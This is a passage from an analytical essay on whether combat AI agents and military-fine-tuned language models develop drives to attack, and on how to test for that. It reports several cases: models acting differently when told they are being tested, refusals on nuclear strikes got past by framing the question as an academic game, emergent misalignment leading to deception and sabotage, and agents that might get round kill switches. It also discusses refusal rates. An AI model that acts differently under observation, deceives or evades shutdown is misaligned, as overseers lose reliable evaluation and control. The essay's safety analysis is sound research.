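None of the eight terms rewards the win itself, and none rewards breaking off.

The designers had a reason for scoring the means. The simulator counted damage only when the nose pointed within a degree of the opponent at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, which a beginner would hardly ever manage. Scoring the means also seems to have produced better fighters. When the choosing network was rewarded only for gun aim, given and received, the agent won 91 more of its 300 test fights than it lost. Two later versions, which were also penalised for pointing away and flying low, finished 119 and 126 ahead. Their starting positions in training also differed slightly, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement.

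Rewarding a position can nevertheless compete with finishing the fight. One of the three networks earns about 1 point per step for sitting behind the opponent and pointing roughly at it, and 3 more for each step with the gun on target. Each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a reward, so tailing the opponent indefinitely without hitting it is worth about 100 points. Firing earns 4 points per step, but only until the opponent is destroyed. If that takes *n* steps, the total is

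$$4\left(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{\,n-1}\right) = 400\,(1 - 0.99^n),$$

which exceeds 100 only when *n* is at least 29, or a little over half a second. If the gun would destroy the opponent faster than that, the network would earn more by following it around. This ignores the smaller terms and an opponent's attempts to escape, but it has the ingredients of the means-as-ends theorems: a goal the agent reaches at most once per fight and a rewarded position where it can linger.

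In practice the agent finished most of its fights. The version that Pope and colleagues entered in the contest won 191 of its 300 test fights, 183 of them with the gun. The network that did the choosing had no reward for tailing, which may have kept the incentive to tail from mattering.

### If the opponent yields or the mission ends

Every training fight ended after 300 seconds or when one aircraft's health reached zero, so the agent never encountered anything after a fight. The simulator gave it both aircraft's positions, movements and health, but no signal for surrender or recall.

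If an opponent gave up and flew straight and level, the agent could easily get behind it, and every reward for attacking would still apply. Pope and colleagues made the reward for closing in from behind largest at long range, to discourage overshooting, so the agent would also be strongly rewarded for chasing an opponent that fled. It would therefore probably attack in both cases. Pope and colleagues didn't test either one, although they did train the agent against an opponent that moved at random.

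Such an attack would be useless or criminal, but it would be poor evidence of a drive, since the agent can't detect a surrender and so can't disregard one. To learn anything about its desires, experimenters would first have to give it a surrender signal and train it in fights where the signal mattered. The agent also can't end a mission, because it produces only commands for the throttle and control surfaces, so someone else has to switch it off.

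Other air-combat projects reward winning as well as position. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), a victory scores +1,000, a defeat −1,000 and anything else 0, so letting an opponent go scores 1,000 less than shooting it down. Agents also earn reward for pointing the aircraft's nose at the enemy. *BVR Sim* (2026), a training environment for combat with long-range missiles, has separate reward terms for closing in, launching a missile and the missile's outcome. Developers can switch off each term, so it would be fairly easy to test whether rewarding launches makes agents fire pointlessly.

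Van Hamersveld's team rewarded their drone for keeping the target in the centre of the camera image. Because the drone could keep collecting that reward by following the target without hitting it, they added an interception bonus proportional to the time remaining, which makes up for the reward lost by finishing early. The drone later intercepted a real aircraft whose pilot was making evasive manoeuvres. Its training episodes could end in a hit, a miss, a lost target, a stall, a breach of the height or area limits, or a timeout, but not in an order to turn back. A drive that outlasts the mission is hardly a concern with a drone like this, because an armed version would blow itself up.

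The question matters more for full-sized aircraft because they are reused. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the US Air Force's AI-flown F-16 did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

### Whether training for surveillance or autonomy spreads

The fear with language models is more that training one to do harm will change its whole character, as in emergent misalignment, than that it will acquire one narrow taste. In a small experiment in March 2026, researchers tried to test this for the military uses then in dispute. They fine-tuned copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples each. Two sets showed erosion of users' privacy, one mild and one strong, and a third showed rash action without human approval. The researchers then asked each copy open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the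 world.

The original model gave misaligned answers 0.25% of the time. The rate was 11.25% after training on strong privacy erosion, 0.25% after training on the mild version, and 0.00% after training on rash autonomy.

The experimenters warned that using frontier models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons creates a significant risk of emergent misalignment. Their result doesn't support the warning about weapons. They used no weapons data because they thought the dispute was really about autonomy, and the autonomy data had no detectable effect. The result doesn't show that weapons training is safe either, because it comes from one small model, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models more than 30 times as large.

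Even the surveillance result is less direct evidence than it seems, because the training examples gave users bad advice, such as not to bother with two-factor authentication. Like the reckless medical advice in earlier experiments, this harms the person asking. A model that tracks a suspect for the police harms someone else, at its user's request and perhaps lawfully. That difference could determine whether the training makes a model misaligned, since training on insecure code written for a security class didn't. To test this, an experiment would need examples of a model tracking people or selecting targets for an authorised user, and matching examples in which the user had no authority.

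Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less often could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They also found that models that were better aligned to begin with deteriorated more when trained on insecure code. This is a problem for a ministry, which would presumably want to start from a well-behaved commercial model. However, they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

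Training on military knowledge barely changed refusals in the one case with published figures. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 sensitive questions written by US Army veterans to 34 models. EdgeRunner 20B, which was trained on 1.6 million military examples, refused 96.7% of the questions, and the model it was built from refused 97.0%. Refusal rates don't measure whether the model's character changed in other ways.

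### How language models judge war

Researchers have tested language models on decisions about war for several years, and the early results were alarming. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated simulated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could respond more aggressively than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

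Newer studies suggest a less consistent pattern. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. When the researchers repeated each escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Choices that vary this much by country or between attempts are weak evidence of a desire for war.

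*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that models in simulated crises readily threatened nuclear attack but rarely chose all-out war. They never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. This resembles difficulty stopping when persistence brings no benefit, though refusing to concede can also be a bargaining strategy.

The most informative study here is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty recent models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given low or high forecasts of the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Across the 32 possible combinations, the average rating was 20.72. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings in 17 of the 20 models. We would expect this if the models treated war as a means, because something that wanted war for its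 own sake would care less about whether it succeeded.

Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start. The average fell to 7.29, and every model became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to 0.06. Civilian deaths became the most influential factor for 12 models, mostly because the chance of success and public support lost influence rather than because the models gave civilians much more weight. A ministry that told a model it was being tested for good values would get a misleading picture of how the model advises when it isn't told this.

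Rewording a request can also get past a refusal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models declined to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study would make the same decision when it was framed as a move in an academic game.

This evidence covers only what models recommend when asked. No study here tested whether a model would bring up an attack unprompted, or work for the chance to plan one. The models' answers are also inconsistent, and even consistent answers are a poor guide to what models will work for.

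### Three positions and a lawsuit

People who fear that training a model to kill will affect its behaviour elsewhere can point to emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Nobody had predicted that result, and nobody can yet tell from a set of military examples whether training on them would have the same effect. But the insecure code implied malice towards the user, which training for lawful combat need not do.

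The opposing view, that a narrow system under human command has no wants that could spread, is right about classifiers and mostly right about combat policies. Combat policies may have a limited desire in the functional sense, as maze agents that collect useless keys do, but it is unlikely to spread. A network that controls only a throttle and some flaps cannot seek out conflict, and it lacks the anger and rivalry that former fighters who came to enjoy violence had to build on. Human command is a weaker reassurance, because it helps only if the commander notices the problem in time and can stop the system. The argument also loses force once a language model plans the operation and controls other software, as the hacking incidents showed.

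Soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question in an emergency. The general-purpose models they tested answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the veterans' questions. The company behind the study sells military models, and the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so refusals in everyday military use are presumably less common. Still, the case against refusals is reasonable. Refusing to explain how a roadside bomb works doesn't make a model better at calling off a strike. FitzGerald and colleagues also want to remove only the safety behaviour that interferes with a mission.

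All three positions have some bearing on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though it was mostly about who controls the technology. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough, not because fighting would change what Claude wants. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier controls the lawful uses of a system they depend on. One federal court set the label aside in August, and another upheld a parallel one in September.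 Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and in November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

Contract terms govern how a customer uses a model, and using a model doesn't change its weights. The question of spread arises only if someone retrains the model, for instance because it keeps refusing the work.

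### Designing for restraint

Most of the design choices that follow from this evidence concern how to reward an agent for not attacking. Developers can't expect training to produce an agent that stops if no reward term favours stopping. They could reward an agent for breaking off when it is recalled, when the opponent yields or when the target turns out to be the wrong one. The nearest precedent is Anthropic's exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure. These seem to have reduced biased reasoning, but they involved hacking tasks, not weapons.

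Penalties for a wrongful attack also have to be larger than they might seem. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent earns a "killing reward" but loses more for some mistakes, so that one that shoots down two opponents and then strays out of bounds ends with a net loss. That works when the agent knows where the boundary is. Surrender is harder to recognise. Suppose an agent earns *W* for shooting down an opponent that is still fighting, loses *L* for shooting one that has yielded, and gets nothing for holding fire. If it puts the chance of surrender at *q*, holding fire is better when

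$$qL > (1-q)\,W.$$

If the penalty equals the reward, the agent will fire unless it estimates the chance of surrender at more than 50%. To make it hold fire at a 5% chance, the penalty must be more than 19 times the reward. Holding fire against an armed opponent is also dangerous, which raises the required penalty further.

Training should include plenty of situations in which attack gains nothing, such as withdrawals, decoys and patrols that meet no enemy. A simulation in which every flight ends in combat includes none. The agent also needs inputs that let it recognise these situations. The share of them that small agents needed in training varied between games, and nobody knows what share a combat policy would need.

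For language models, developers can stop fine-tuning early or, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes, mix general safety examples into the new data. No one has published results for either method on military data. A separate switch that cuts off a combat policy's commands is a simpler safeguard, because it works whatever the policy's goals are. It's less dependable for an agent with access to other software, because the agent might find a way round it.

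### Testing before use

The five signs of intrinsic desire translate into tests that developers could run in simulation.

| Sign | Combat policy | Military language model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence without payoff | Stop rewarding hits and see how long a copy that is still learning keeps attacking | Cancel the mission and see whether it goes on planning the strike |
| Working for access | Put the opponent behind a costly detour, with nothing to gain from a fight | Offer a targeting task only after a long, dull one |
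| Preference over the payoff | Give full reward for an opponent's retreat and see whether the agent lets it go | Offer a settlement that achieves every stated aim |
| Rebound after deprivation | Fly many patrols without an enemy, if the agent has memory | Assign weeks of logistics, if it keeps records between tasks |
| Seeking new occasions | Add neutral aircraft and empty airspace | Give it free time and a live sensor feed |

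No published study seems to have run any of these tests on a combat agent or a military language model. Each test would need a comparison, such as a copy of the system trained on reconnaissance, because an agent that keeps attacking might keep doing anything it was trained to do.

Developers would have to run the language-model tests both with and without hints that the model is being tested, because a single sentence changed the behaviour of Chupilkin's models so much. They would also need a great many runs. A system that attacked without reason on 1% of missions would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 test missions without doing so.
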